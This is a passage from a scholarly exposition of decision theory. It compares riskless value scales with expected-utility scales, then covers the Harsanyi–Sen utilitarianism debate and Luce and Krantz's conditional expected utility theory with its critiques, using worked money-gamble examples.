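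The bridging condition implies that an even gamble is worth its midpoint on the scale, because a certain outcome $x$ is the same as $\langle x,x\rangle$. The toss for £70 or nothing is therefore worth £25. We can produce a 1/4 chance of £70 by tossing a coin twice and paying £70 only if both tosses come up heads. If the first toss comes up heads, the woman faces an even gamble between £70 and £0, which we can replace with £25. That leaves an even gamble between £25 and £0, which is worth £10, and £10 has value 0.25.

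For a 3/4 chance, we pay £70 unless both tosses come up tails. If the first toss is heads, she wins £70, and if it is tails, she again faces a gamble worth £25. The whole lottery is as good as an even gamble between £70 and £25, so it is worth £45, which has value 0.75.

With more tosses, we can produce any probability of the form $m/2^n$, and the value of that chance of £70 always equals the probability. No number of tosses gives exactly 1/3, but 5/16, 21/64 and 85/256 come ever closer, so by continuity a 1/3 chance of £70 has value 1/3. Any sum $x$ is therefore as good as a gamble that pays £70 with probability $v(x)$ and otherwise nothing. Substituting such gambles for the sums in a larger lottery shows that the lottery's value is the expectation of $v$, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility.

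Substitution is essential here. Someone could use Carla's kind of rule but with $\varphi(0.5)=0.5$ and $\varphi(0.25)=0.3$. She would satisfy the bridging condition for every even gamble, because each outcome would have weight 0.5, but she would value a quarter chance of £70 at 0.3 instead of its expected utility of 0.25.

Bouyssou and Vansnick use the same repeated halving in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque* to prove a more general result about a person who can also compare differences between lotteries. If her lotteries have both an expected utility scale and a difference scale, the two scales agree up to the choice of unit and zero if and only if an even mixture of two lotteries always lies halfway between them. Allais published a theorem in 1985 implying that the scales must always agree. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject it because their proof shows that the halving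 condition is necessary.

### Comparing improvements state by state

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, object that such a bridging condition begs the question, because it is "too direct a way" of making the scales agree. Someone who doubts that strength of preference alone should govern risky choice will doubt the condition for the same reason. It would be better to derive the condition from independently plausible assumptions.

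*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (Sarin 1982) offers such assumptions. The person now compares changes from one act to another, as well as changes from one outcome to another. If she regards the change from act $b$ to act $a$ as equal to the change from act $b'$ to act $a'$ in every state of the world, she must regard the two changes as equal overall. A key assumption is that her comparison of changes in one state does not depend on what the acts have in common in the other states.

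We can see how this works with a fair coin. Write $[x,y]$ for the act that pays $x$ on heads and $y$ on tails.

1. The change from [£25, £0] to [£70, £0] equals the change from [£0, £0] to [£25, £0]. On heads the two improvements are equal, and on tails nothing changes.
2. The change from [£25, £0] to [£25, £25] equals the change from [£0, £0] to [£0, £25]. On tails the improvements are the same, and on heads nothing changes.
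3. Because the coin is fair, [£25, £0] and [£0, £25] are equally good, so they are equal improvements on [£0, £0].

Therefore, going from [£25, £0] to [£70, £0] is exactly as big an improvement as going from [£25, £0] to [£25, £25]. Both changes start from the same act, so [£70, £0] and [£25, £25] must be equally good, and the gamble is worth £25, as Anna thinks.

Beth would reject the second step. Suppose she judges each gamble by the certain sum she finds equally good. Then, on the scale of $v$, [£0, £0] is worth 0, [£0, £25] and [£25, £0] are each worth 0.125, and [£25, £25] is worth 0.5. Raising the payment on tails from £0 to £25 adds 0.125 if heads pays nothing, but 0.375 if heads pays £25. She can easily explain the difference, because the change makes her certain of £25 only in the second case.

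Savage's axioms include a similar requirement, usually called the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts must not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Beth obeys it, because she prefers £25 to £0 on tails whatever heads pays. Sarin's condition applies the requirement to how much better one act is than another, as well as to which is better. Dyer and Sarin (1981) point out in *Relative Risk Aversion* that neither Savage's axioms nor those of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantee Sarin's condition.

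Beth can reject the stronger condition without contradicting herself, unless the only way risk may matter to her is through the value of what she receives, which is the point in dispute. One could defend the condition by noting that only one state will occur, so if the coin lands on tails, the payment on heads makes no difference to how much better off £25 leaves her. But Beth is comparing acts before the toss, when she doesn't know which state will occur, and she cares about getting rid of the risk. So Sarin's conditions make it clearer what Anna accepts, but Beth need not accept it.

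### Reading differences from gambles

Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, derives strengths of preference from preferences between bets, much as in the example of money and queuing time. This reverses the order of Sarin's argument, which derives preferences from strengths of preference between acts.

Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage’s*, theory, give a simpler version. Suppose a person is indifferent between the two bets in each row:

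| first bet | second bet |
|---|---|
| $310 if candidate 1 wins, otherwise $0 | $200 if candidate 1 wins, otherwise $100 |
| $520 if candidate 1 wins, otherwise $0 | $400 if candidate 1 wins, otherwise $100 |

In both rows, the first bet pays $100 less if candidate 1 loses. Getting $310 instead of $200 if the candidate wins exactly makes up for this, and so does getting $520 instead of $400. By this measure, the two improvements are equal. Tradeoff consistency requires that improving any outcome in such an equality breaks it. If the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and she always prefers more money, she maximises expected utility if and only if she satisfies tradeoff consistency.

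This theorem needs no bridging condition, but the scale it provides may not be $v$. Beth's bets follow expected utility, but they reveal differences in $\sqrt{v}$. On that scale, the step from £0 to £10 equals the step from £10 to £70, although she judges the second step to be three times as great an improvement. Carla's choices don't follow expected utility, even though some of them reveal the right scale. If we use only tosses in which heads pays more than tails, her weights are constant, and her indifferences reveal exactly the differences in $v$. Contradictions appear when we also use tosses in which tails pays more.

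### Intrinsic risk aversion

Suppose you find three oranges for certain exactly as good as an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble offers four on average, so you are risk-averse by the usual definition. Dyer and Sarin, who give this example, would call you relatively risk-neutral if going from none to three is as great an improvement for you as going from three to eight, because your choice then reflects only how much you value oranges and not an aversion to risk.

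To measure what is left over, they compare the midpoint of the gamble on the scale of $v$ with the sum for certain that the person finds as good as the gamble. The toss for £70 or nothing pays £35 on average, and its midpoint is £25. Beth values the toss at £10, which is £25 less than the average. Of that difference, £10 reflects the declining value of money to her and £15 reflects her dislike of risk. David Bell and Howard Raiffa called the second part intrinsic risk aversion. The two parts can have opposite signs. Someone with the same $v$ who values the toss at £30 is risk-averse by the usual definition, since £30 is less than the £35 average, but she likes risk in Dyer and Sarin's sense, since £30 is more than the £25 midpoint.

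There is a corresponding formula for small risks. John Pratt's standard measure of risk aversion at a sum $x$ is $r(x)=-u''(x)/u'(x)$, and the same expression for the value function, $m(x)=-v''(x)/v'(x)$, measures how fast the value of extra money declines. If we write risky utility as a function of value, $u(x)=h(v(x))$, and differentiate twice, we obtain

$$r(x)=m(x)+v'(x)\left(-\frac{h''(v)}{h'(v)}\right).$$

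The last bracket measures intrinsic risk aversion. It is zero for Anna, for whom $h$ is a straight line, and $1/(2v)$ for Beth.

Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's intrinsic risk aversion should be constant. If it is constant, then apart from the choice of unit and zero, $u$ must be $v$ itself, $-e^{-kv}$ for someone who dislikes risk, or $e^{kv}$ for someone who likes it, with $k$ positive. These are the only smooth forms for which adding the same amount of value to every outcome never changes a choice between gambles. Beth's rule lacks this property. It also treats £0 as special, because she takes the square root of value measured from £0, but nothing in her comparisons of differences justifies this.

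If Bell and Raiffa are right, one question about a gamble is enough to get from $v$ to $u$. Someone who values the toss at £10 must have a $k$ of about 2.44, and this fixes her choices between all other lotteries over these sums. Dyer and Sarin suggest a further shortcut for cases like that of a car buyer who may be able to answer questions about gambles on price but not on appearance. If her attitude to risk is the same for both, we can work it out from price and apply it to her value function for appearance. They only hypothesize that it is the same.

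Some theorists think the two scales should be the same. John Harsanyi held that a person's preferences between lotteries ought to depend only on how strongly she prefers the outcomes. Allais also held that the two scales must be the same whenever a risky utility exists, but unlike Harsanyi, he rejected expected utility. As Bouyssou and Vansnick recount, Allais argued in Paris in 1952 that a theory of risk must take account of the spread of the outcomes' values around their average. If $u$ is just $v$, expected utility does not depend on this spread, and £25 for certain must be as good as the toss.

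Defenders of expected utility replied in two ways. Savage denied that a riskless value function exists or can be measured. Others, including Luce, Raiffa and Fishburn, said that $u$ and $v$ represent different preferences and need not agree, so $u$ can already include a person's attitude to the spread. Beth illustrates the second reply, because she penalises the spread while obeying every axiom for lotteries. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer defend expected utility as the sum of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their chances.

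Wakker wants to keep a single scale for outcomes and represent attitudes to risk separately. Wakker argues that mass became a central concept in physics only when different methods of measuring it gave the same result, and that utility should likewise be one quantity with many uses. Rank-dependent utility makes this possible because it represents Carla's caution through her weights and keeps $v$ as her only scale for outcomes. Wakker has three objections to transforming $v$ into a separate $u$. Measurement error and distorted probabilities may explain the apparent differences between the scales, the known counterexamples to expected utility still apply to the resulting theory, and it is doubtful whether we can observe $v$ at all.

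The second objection is strong if the aim is to describe what people do. Beth cannot make both of the common choices in Allais's lottery tickets example, however she transforms her scale, because no utility function fits them. Someone like Carla can make both if her function $\varphi$ adds more weight when a chance rises from 99% to 100% than when it rises from 33% to 34%, and if the two prizes have suitable values for her.

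Carla's rule is less attractive as advice about how to choose, and her case shows a weakness that Wakker acknowledges. In an even gamble between £25 and another sum, the other sum has weight 0.6 while it is below £25. Its weight drops to 0.4 as soon as it rises above £25, only because its place in the order has changed.

### Harsanyi, Sen and the measurement of well-being

The same gap is at the centre of a long dispute in ethics. A theorem Harsanyi published in 1955 assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries, and a ranking of the lotteries by how good they are overall, all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto condition, by which one lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expectation of a weighted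 sum of the individuals' risky utilities. Harsanyi took this as a new justification of utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being.

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities", only numbers that predict choices between lotteries. Suppose Beth has a sister with the same preferences, and the two count equally. Harsanyi's formula then adds up $\sqrt{v}$. It ranks giving each sister £10 (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) as equally good as giving one of them £70 and the other nothing (1 + 0 = 1). If $v$ measures their well-being, however, the totals are 0.5 and 1, and a utilitarian should prefer giving £70 to one sister. By that measure, Harsanyi's formula is closer to prioritarianism, which gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off.

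Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call the numbers welfare while using them to choose policies, and described Sen's proposal as a "camouflage operation". His reply does not answer the objection, because the two measures lead to different policies for the sisters.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces Sen's criticism to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal. The theory starts only from a ranking of lotteries, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. For instance, ranking lotteries by the exponential of their expected utility gives the same order, but the overall good would then no longer be a sum of the individual utility numbers.

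Weymark considers two attempts to defend Harsanyi. The first, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, draws on a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had ignored. Weymark accepts that they are right about the feature, but argues that it is not a compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. The second, also by Broome, uses a strength-of-preference relation in addition to the expected utility axioms, so it relies on the same kind of judgement that a bridging condition has to connect to lotteries.

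Fleurbaey and Mongin try to defend Harsanyi without assuming the connection directly. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks outcomes without risk by the sum of people's well-being. They then assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that satisfies both the expected utility axioms and the Pareto condition. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the well-being of two people. The utilitarian's own risky utility depends only on the total, so it has the form $f(z_1+z_2)$. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a sum of the individuals' risky utilities, with any weights absorbed into them. Hence

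$$f(z_1+z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2).$$

If we transfer a little well-being from one person to the other, the left side does not change, so the gain in one term on the right must equal the loss in the other, whatever their starting levels of well-being. Under mild conditions, only straight lines with the same slope satisfy this, so each person's risky utility is a positive affine transformation of her well-being.

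The proof is correct, but the example of the sisters shows how strong the assumption about lotteries is. One option gives each sister £25. The other tosses a coin to decide which sister gets £70 and which gets nothing. Total well-being, measured by $v$, is 1 under the first option and 1 however the coin lands under the second. A utilitarian who adds up $v$ and satisfies the expected utility axioms must therefore find the two options equally good. But each sister values the toss at only £10, so both prefer the certain £25, and that option is better by the Pareto condition.

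Anyone who takes $v$ as the measure of well-being can drop the Pareto condition for lotteries, on the grounds that the sisters' dislike of risk does not affect how well off either ends up. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be strange for Harsanyi to do so. That seems a fair defence of Harsanyi's consistency, but it gives Sen no reason to accept the condition.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is largely about words. A cubic package that is "twice as big" as another may have twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People could say which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't settle how to measure how much better they were. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word more precise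 by tying it to risky utility, just as physicists made "mass" more precise after relativity.

This may be right about how earlier utilitarians used the word, but it does not make Beth's two scales agree. She has compared improvements in enough detail to fix $v$, and her choices between gambles fix a different $u$. If we decided that by "as great an improvement" she must mean whatever her choices between gambles reveal, the scales would agree by definition, but her original judgements would no longer be independent evidence about how she should choose.

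## Deriving probabilities and utilities together from conditional acts

Beth's choices reveal a risky utility because we know the chances in every gamble we offer her. But people often have no agreed probabilities and must rely on their own estimates. Luce and Krantz showed in 1971 how a person's preferences between acts can determine her probabilities and her utility function together. Chapter 8 of *Foundations of Measurement* contains the proof. The theorem uses no comparisons of improvements, so it does not link $u$ to $v$. Beth can satisfy all its axioms with $\sqrt{v}$ as her utility. Carla does not maximise the expected value of any utility function, so she violates at least one axiom.

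### Acts that cover only some of the states

An event is a set of states, such as all the ways it might rain tomorrow. A conditional act assigns an outcome to each state in one event and to no other states. We write $f_A$ for a conditional act on event $A$. If $A$ is rain, $f_A$ might pay £10 in light rain and £25 in heavy rain, and leave open what happens if it stays dry.

If $A$ and $B$ have no states in common, we can join $f_A$ to a conditional act $g_B$ to form $f_A\cup g_B$, which has the outcomes of $f_A$ in $A$ and those of $g_B$ in $B$. If $g_B$ pays £45 in dry weather, the joined act covers all weathers and is an ordinary act. We can also restrict an act to part of its event, for example by keeping only what $f_A$ pays in heavy rain.

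The person has to rank all the conditional acts, including those conditional on different events. For example, she might prefer £25 given rain to £10 given dry weather. The chance of rain doesn't matter to this comparison, because she supposes in one case that it rains and in the other that it doesn't.

### The axioms and the theorem

Fishburn sets out the system's nine axioms in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980. Six are substantive, in that anyone whose preferences have the representation below must satisfy them. In what follows, the events $A$ and $B$ have no states in common, and neither is null, which means roughly that the person thinks each could happen.

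1. Weak order: she can compare any two conditional acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
2. Null events: an event $N$ is null exactly when adding it to an act never matters, so that $f_{A\cup N}\sim f_A$ for every such act. Any part of a null event is null.
3. Averaging: if $f_A\sim g_B$, then $f_A\cup g_B\sim f_A$. Joining two equally good acts gives another that is just as good.
4. Sure thing: $f_A\succsim f'_A$ exactly when $f_A\cup g_B\succsim f'_A\cup g_B$. What happens in $B$ does not affect which act on $A$ is better.
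5. Matching differences: suppose $f^i_A\sim g^i_B$ for $i=1,2,3,4$. If the difference between $f^1_A$ and $f^2_A$ is at least as great as that between $f^3_A$ and $f^4_A$, then the same holds for the matching acts on $B$. We compare differences on $A$ by what makes up for them on $B$. If $f^3_A\cup h_B\sim f^4_A\cup h'_B$ and $f^1_A\cup h_B\succsim f^2_A\cup h'_B$, the difference between $f^1_A$ and $f^2_A$ is at least as great. For differences on $B$, we use changes on $A$ in the same way.
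6. Archimedean axiom: every strictly bounded standard sequence of acts is finite, where the same change on another event makes up for each step.

The other three axioms demand a rich domain.

7. Closure: if $f_A$ and $g_B$ are among the acts she ranks, so is $f_A\cup g_B$. So is the restriction of any act to any part of its event that is not null.
8. Nontriviality: there are at least three non-null events with no states in common, and she does not find all acts equally good.
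9. Solvability: for every $g_B$ there is an act $h_A\sim g_B$. Also, if $f'_A\cup g_B\succsim f_{A\cup B}\succsim f''_A\cup g_B$, there is an $h_A$ with $h_A\cup g_B\sim f_{A\cup B}$.

Given these axioms, there are a probability function $P$ on events and a utility function $u$ on conditional acts such that $f_A\succsim g_B$ exactly when $u(f_A)\geq u(g_B)$, and

$$u(f_A\cup g_B)=P(A\mid A\cup B)\,u(f_A)+P(B\mid A\cup B)\,u(g_B).$$

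The utility of a joined act is thus an average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by each event's probability given that one of the events occurs. Only null events have probability zero. $P$ is unique, and $u$ is unique up to positive affine transformation.

So far only acts have utilities. To give them to outcomes, Luce and Krantz add two axioms. Each outcome $x$ must be the constant result $x_A$ of a conditional act on at least one event, which is another demand for richness. And a constant outcome must be equally good on every event where it is available, so that $x_A\sim x_B$. The utility of an act is then the expected utility of its outcomes. If $A$ has finitely many states,

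$$u(f_A)=\sum_{s\in A}P(s\mid A)\,u(f_A(s)).$$

### Separating how likely from how good

The proof begins with additive measurement, as in Wakker's example of money and queuing time. Take three non-null events $A$, $B$ and $C$ that do not overlap. An act on all three has three components. The sure-thing axiom, solvability and the Archimedean axiom then give a scale that adds up across events. She ranks the acts by

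$$\varphi_A(f_A)+\varphi_B(g_B)+\varphi_C(h_C).$$

The number $\varphi_A(f_A)$ depends on both how good $f_A$ is and how much $A$ counts. Comparisons between acts on different events let us separate the two. By solvability, each act on $A$ has an equally good counterpart on $B$. By the matching of differences, if two differences between acts on $A$ are equal, so are the differences between their counterparts. As measures of how good acts are, $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_B$ therefore differ only in unit and zero. So there is a single $u$ with $\varphi_A=w_Au$ and $\varphi_B=w_Bu$, apart from additive constants, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are positive weights.

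Now let $x$ be the utility of the joined act $f_A\cup g_B$. Solvability supplies an act on $A$ and an act on $B$ that each have utility $x$ too. By the averaging axiom, joining those two gives an act as good as $f_A\cup g_B$. The totals must be equal, so

$$(w_A+w_B)\,x=w_A\,u(f_A)+w_B\,u(g_B),$$

and $x$ is the weighted average in the theorem. The same reasoning with $C$ in the background shows that the weight of $A\cup B$ is $w_A+w_B$. Weights add up as probabilities do, and dividing each by the weight of the whole set of states gives $P$. A change in the unit of $u$ multiplies all the weights by the same number, which cancels when we divide, so $P$ has no arbitrary unit.

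For an example with two events, suppose a woman receives a sum that depends on tomorrow's weather, and is indifferent between the two bets in each row:

| first bet | second bet |
|---|---|
| £0 if rain, £10 if dry | £25 if rain, £0 if dry |
| £0 if rain, £25 if dry | £25 if rain, £10 if dry |
| £0 if rain, £45 if dry | £25 if rain, £25 if dry |
| £0 if rain, £70 if dry | £25 if rain, £45 if dry |

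In every row, getting £25 instead of nothing if it rains makes up for getting one step less if it is dry. The four steps are therefore equal in utility, and the five sums again have utilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Suppose she also finds each sum as good given rain as given dry weather. Then £25 in the rain has utility 0.5. If $p$ is her probability of rain, the first row requires $0.25(1-p)=0.5p$, so $p=1/3$. A new bet that pays £70 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry has expected utility 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.5, so we can predict that she will find it as good as £25 for certain. Strictly, the theorem needs a third event, which we could get by dividing dry weather into cloudy and sunny. Fishburn notes that two events suffice with stronger independence axioms.

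Her probability of rain depends on how she compares outcomes in rain with outcomes in dry weather. Suppose the shops close when it rains, so she finds £25 given rain only as good as £10 given dry weather, while £0 is equally good in both. She might still have all four indifferences in the table, but £25 given rain now has utility 0.25. The first row then requires $0.25(1-p)=0.25p$, so her probability of rain is 1/2.

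Her bets alone would not show which of the two cases is true. Savage's theory would yield a probability of 1/3 in both, because it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems share this assumption and so cannot correctly represent people for whom the value of an outcome depends on the state. Luce and Krantz's basic theorem can represent these people correctly, because only the two further axioms for outcomes introduce the assumption.

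### What changes from Savage's theory

Savage requires every outcome to be available in every state. Someone who takes a plane cannot have a car crash on the way, yet a Savage-style model of her journey may have to include an act that results in a car crash whatever happens. Luce and Krantz require only that, for each outcome, some act yields it throughout some event, and their basic theorem needs no constant acts at all.

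Conditional acts also allow a simpler description of the states. Fishburn imagines a traveller who will go from New York to Boston by air or by bus. Suppose the flight has a 0.2 chance of being late and the bus a 0.3 chance. Each of Savage's states describes both journeys, as in "flight late, bus on time", so his probability function must also include the chance that both are late, which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Luce and Krantz have one set of states for the flight and another for the bus. The expected utility of each journey depends only on what may happen on that journey, so the traveller can choose without knowing the chance that both are late.

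The theory also avoids Savage's requirement that the states divide ever more finely, but it needs infinitely many levels of utility instead. If $f_A$ is better than $g_B$, the joined act lies strictly between them, and by solvability some act on $A$ is as good as the joined act. Joining that act to $g_B$ produces another level, and this can be repeated without end. A person with finitely many states and outcomes therefore cannot satisfy all nine axioms.

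Solvability also implies that utilities have the same range on every non-null event. If a flight could end in a fatal crash, then even the event "the bus is two minutes late" must have a conditional act that is just as bad. Luce and Krantz acknowledge that this condition is strong, but they show that their richness assumptions are weaker overall than Savage's. Closure causes the most trouble, because it requires the person to rank acts that may not make sense.

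### What joining a flight to a bus journey means

Let $A$ be the set of states describing the flight's circumstances and $B$ the set for the bus. Then $f_A$ might be flying with a particular airline and $g_B$ travelling with a particular bus company. Closure requires the traveller to rank $f_A\cup g_B$, and the theorem gives its utility as $P(A)u(f_A)+P(B)u(g_B)$. But $P(A)$ has no obvious interpretation as a probability. One of the states in $A$ will occur whether or not she flies, and one of the states in $B$ will occur whether or not she takes the bus, so if $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ were the probabilities of these events, both would be 1.

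Balch pointed out in 1974 that $f_A\cup g_B$ also cannot mean that she will take either the flight or the bus, whichever she prefers. Suppose the flight has utility 0.8 and the bus 0.4. With a free choice she would fly, so the joined act should be worth 0.8 and $P(A)$ should be 1. The axioms also imply that some bus journey is better than some flight, and for that pair $P(A)$ should be 0. But the theorem assigns $A$ a single probability, strictly between 0 and 1.

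Krantz and Luce contributed a commentary to the exchange that year. According to Fishburn, they favour a reading in which a separate event, such as a coin toss, decides between the two journeys. $P(A)$ is then the traveller's probability that the toss sends her by air. If she thinks the coin is fair, the joined act is worth 0.6, as the formula requires.

This makes sense of every joined act, but some are quite intricate. Suppose we join flying in foul weather to taking the bus in fair weather. The traveller must imagine learning that either the device has chosen the flight and the weather is foul, or it has chosen the bus and the weather is fair. If foul weather has probability 0.3 and the device is a fair coin, the flight has a conditional probability of 0.3. If the device chooses the flight only a quarter of the time, that probability falls to

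$$\frac{0.3\times 0.25}{0.3\times 0.25+0.7\times 0.75}=0.125.$$

So $P$ depends on the device as well as on the weather, though the axioms never mention a device. Krantz and his co-authors had themselves criticised theories that rely on random devices for assuming the probabilities instead of deriving them from preferences. They can reply that their own theory needs no stated probability for the device, since the probability the traveller gives it can be derived from her preferences. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but in practice she must still rank many arrangements that nobody would offer her. Fishburn concludes that the theory has serious difficulties of interpretation and rates Savage's among the best, although it too uses artificial acts.

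Balch and Fishburn proposed an alternative in which each act has its own set of states with its own probabilities. The basic objects are pairs $fA$, meaning that the person does $f$ and the event $A$ occurs. An act can therefore change how likely an event is. Luce and Krantz let an act limit which states are relevant, but all acts on the same event must share the same probabilities within it. To let probabilities vary by act, Balch and Fishburn assume strong structural conditions and use lotteries over act–event pairs. They therefore also need a random device, whose probabilities they assume.

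### Probabilities for one's own acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, objects to the theory on a different ground, the principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts among which the person is choosing. When someone decides whether to take an umbrella, she considers the consequences of each option and how much she would like them. The probability that she will take the umbrella plays no part in her decision, so we cannot infer it from her preferences or her choice.

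Bets can't reveal how likely a woman thinks she is to take her umbrella. We can infer how likely she thinks rain is from the odds she accepts in a bet on rain. But if we offer her a bet that she will take her umbrella, she can take it and collect the winnings, so she will accept whatever the odds if the prize makes carrying it worthwhile.

People say that they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn thinks such a remark is a prediction about the situations they will face, for instance that the weather will be too cold for shorts to be the best choice. This may not cover every case, since a smoker can be fairly sure that she will light another cigarette even while she is deciding whether to. But even if such expectations exist, Spohn's arguments need only show that preferences between her options do not reveal them, because Luce and Krantz claim to derive all their probabilities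 from preferences.

The principle also excludes unconditional probabilities for events that depend on what the person does. Suppose a walker thinks she has a 0.2 chance of catching a cold if she takes her umbrella and a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. If she also thinks her overall chance of catching a cold is 0.29, her probability of taking the umbrella must be 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

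Luce and Krantz introduced conditional acts because an act can rule out some states, as flying rules out a car crash. Spohn argues that, on this account, the set $A$ of states compatible with flying contains just those in which the traveller flies. $P(A)$ is then the probability that she flies, so the model implicitly assigns a probability to her own act. The coin reading avoids this by making $P(A)$ the probability that a coin sends her by air. But then the restriction to states in $A$ no longer reflects only what her own act rules out, which was the original reason for conditional acts.

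Spohn offers another reading, in which the person's acts do not influence the states. Every act she can actually perform then covers all the states, as in Savage's theory. A conditional act $f_A$ is one of these acts on the hypothesis that she has learned $A$ is true. The weather bets fit this reading well. Joined acts are also easy to understand, since $f_A\cup g_B$ is an act that follows $f$ in $A$ and $g$ in $B$.

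On this reading, Luce and Krantz represent beliefs no more generally than Savage did. Their advance is in utility. Spohn proves that, under a fairly weak structural condition and a form of the averaging rule that covers infinitely many events, the utility of a conditional act is an expectation of the form

$$u(f_A)=\frac{1}{P(A)}\sum_{s\in A}P(s)\,V(s,f_A(s)),$$

written here for finitely many states. $V$ gives a value to each combination of a state and an outcome, so £25 can be worth less when rain has closed the shops. I​f one is willing to drop the aim of letting acts influence events, this is the most convincing interpretation of the theorem, and it gives a clear reason to prefer it to Savage's.

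Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker took the opposite course and treated acts as events with probabilities of their own. In their theory, acts, states and outcomes are all events, and the same averaging formula gives the utility of one event or another occurring. Spohn rejects this for the same reason as before. It also weakens the result on uniqueness. Unless the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, the preferences may fit several probability functions, with utilities related by

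$$U'=\frac{aU+b}{cU+d}.$$

If $c$ is not zero, this change of scale does not preserve ratios of utility differences. A person could then satisfy all of Bolker's axioms without having a unique cardinal utility.

### Simpler axioms at the cost of additive utility

Luce soon tried to simplify the system. *Conditional expected, extensive utility* (Luce 1972) describes several of the original axioms as quite complex and "a bit artificial", and the proof as very long. It adds an operation that combines outcomes, where $x*y$ means receiving both $x$ and $y$. The person can now combine two conditional acts even if their events overlap, and she receives both outcomes in any state the events share. Combining acts this way replaces joining them. The axioms become easier to understand, and the proof is shorter because it can use known results about quantities that add, such as length.

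In return, utility must be additive, so that $u(x*y)=u(x)+u(y)$. This fixes the zero of the scale and leaves only its unit arbitrary. The woman with the weather bets violates additivity. For her, £10 has utility 0.25, so two payments of £10 would have to have a utility of 0.5, but she only reaches that level at £25. Luce acknowledges that the condition conflicts with the evidence that extra amounts of a single good become less valuable. If utility is additive and more money is always better, utility must be proportional to the amount of money. The person then values every gamble at its average return, which is the rule Bernoulli proposed expected utility to avoid.

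The simpler theorem therefore cannot replace the original for ordinary preferences about money. Luce still used conditional acts in a later book, combining them with repeatable events as an alternative to Savage's framework.

### Whether the theorem can justify the rule

Meacham and Weisberg's example of Holmes suggests that even if someone accepts all the axioms as requirements of rationality, it doesn't follow that she ought to maximise expected utility. After a blow to the head, Holmes wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain course of action will put her there, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, but he no longer maximises expected utility by the standard of his own beliefs and desires.

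The usual argument avoids this gap by assuming that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the person's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think this is bad psychology. Many people who know cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. People also give in to temptation when they know it is against their interests. If preferences respond to fear and impulse as well as belief and desire, we can't infer beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Meacham and Weisberg would instead defend expected utility the way philosophers defend ethical principles, by weighing considerations for and against it and comparing it with judgements about cases.

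The best reply is to claim less for the theorem. If the domain is rich enough, anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks acts in the order given by some expected utility function. So a person who accepts the axioms as requirements has a reason to reject every other kind of ranking. Carla, for example, cannot accept them and keep her rule. This is a substantial conclusion about how to choose, and it requires no assumptions about her mind. But it does not help Holmes, who needs to know *which* expected utility ranking to adopt.

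To help Holmes, we need a further principle that connects preferences with beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg examine a defence of the theorems by David Christensen, who suggests that a rational person prefers to stake a prize on whichever event she thinks more likely. Holmes would violate this principle if his new beliefs ranked events differently from his old ones.

The principle still concerns only how she ranks events by confidence. If her confidence in each event were the square of the probability in the theorem, she would rank all events in the same order and could make all the same bets. But her confidence that a fair coin will land heads would be 0.25, as would her confidence that it will land tails. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* addresses this gap by seeking a theorem which guarantees that the probability function represents a person's confidence, given that confidence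 is a real state of mind.

In practice, we can ask people how likely they think each state is. The woman who values each sum equally in rain and in dry weather bets as if dry weather were twice as likely as rain. If she tells us she is almost certain it will rain, her bets are still consistent with one another, but they do not maximise expected utility by her own estimate. She then has to change either her bets or her estimate, and the axioms do not determine which.

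## Testing whether strength of preference predicts risky choice

Anna, Beth and Carla agree about every improvement in money and disagree only about gambles. To find out which of them real people resemble, we have to measure $v$ and $u$ in the same person by separate methods. If the two scales match, the person chooses like Anna. If they don't, she may have a second scale for gambles, as Beth does, or only one scale but weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities, as Carla does. We can tell these two cases apart by measuring $u$ again with different probabilities in the questions. Beth's choices will still yield $\sqrt{v}$, whereas Carla's will yield a different utility.

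### Methods and their biases

To measure $v$, the experimenter picks a first step, such as from 5,000 to 8,000 francs, and asks questions that extend it into a standard sequence. But experimenters cannot reward people for reporting a strength of preference correctly, because there is nothing to check the report against. Each question also starts from the last answer, so an early mistake affects every later answer.

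Suppes and Winet proposed asking people how much they would pay, which would at least give the answers a familiar unit. In *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) tried to measure in money how strongly people preferred one lottery to another. They refined the questions repeatedly, but people still stated amounts that were too high compared with their later choices.

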